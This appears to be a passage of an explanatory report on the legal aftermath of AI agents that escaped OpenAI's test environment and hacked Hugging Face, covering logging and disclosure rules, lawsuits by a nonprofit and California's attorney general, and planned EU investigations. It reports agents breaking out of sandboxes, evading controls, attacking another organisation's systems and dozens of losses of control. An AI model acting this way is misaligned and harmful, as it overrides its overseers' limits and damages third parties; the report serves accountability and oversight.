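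Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days, so keeping logs for six months would be an improvement. But the duty depends on what the system is for, not on how freely it acts, so an agent that edits a project plan generally won't fall under it. The Act also specifies little about what most logs must contain. It specifically requires a record of who checked a result only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The log of any other high-risk system could therefore comply without showing who approved a decision.

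Duties to reveal an agent are narrower still. California prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator can comply by disclosing the bot, without giving their own name. The EU's rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI and on marking content don't require naming the operator either.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's new law on the most advanced models didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls only if this happens outside evaluations and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody was hurt. In Australia,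 a reporting deadline was still only a recommendation in the government's review of the Medicare breach.

### The nonprofit's suit

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. LASST wants the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

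Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the two California laws that LASST relies on. The first is a computer-crime law that applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes access to it. The second, in effect since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

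OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own, so nobody has to prove that. It is harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The second law removes one defence, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. In the transcripts, some agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. A court would have to decide whether a model's written reasoning can count as a company's knowledge. Since the law doesn't recognise an AI as having intent, LASST would be unwise to depend on that argument.

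Evidence about OpenAI's staff would be safer to rely on. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI had investigated heavy activity by its agents after the outage of 4 July and approved a restart three days later. What the approvers understood at the time could matter more than which of the 700 agents broke in first.

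### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

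Bonta is suing under a law against unfair business practices and another against public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger a community. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also points to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. Its argument about other labs could help if the court measures OpenAI against the rest of the industry, but it could also support the claim that the danger was foreseeable.

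These claims depend more on people and policies than on individual agents. The state has to show what OpenAI told the public, what its staff knew, which precautions they took and how its testing endangered others, but it doesn't have to find the session in which an agent planned the attack.

The number of incidents affects the possible penalty. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every proven violation of the business law. If 80 incidents counted as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If all 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, the total for that attack would be $3.5 million. Counting misleading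 statements to the public could produce a different total. These sums are small for OpenAI, so an order to change its testing or surrender profits would probably matter more.

The state also depends on OpenAI, the company it is suing, for evidence. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this complaint as an accusation of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In August, a coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants a public record of every action the models took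 and every system they touched, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

### The European Commission's plans

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

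The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents. But it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the companies' experiments. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials, so the companies could argue that it doesn't cover an agent that was never supposed to leave the laboratory. The Commission would then have to use the companies' internal records to show what kind of test each agent was taking and whether its model was already on the market.

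### When the provider is also the operator

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in the two lawsuits, as it was with the agents on DSEWiki. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to divide responsibility between the company that made the model and the one that used it. The incidents behind the Commission's plans happened in the companies' own tests, so the provider was the operator there too.

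If a customer had run the agents, the customer and OpenAI could have blamed each other, and a victim might have needed both companies' records to find out who was right. California's law would stop either from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it wouldn't settle how much each had to pay.
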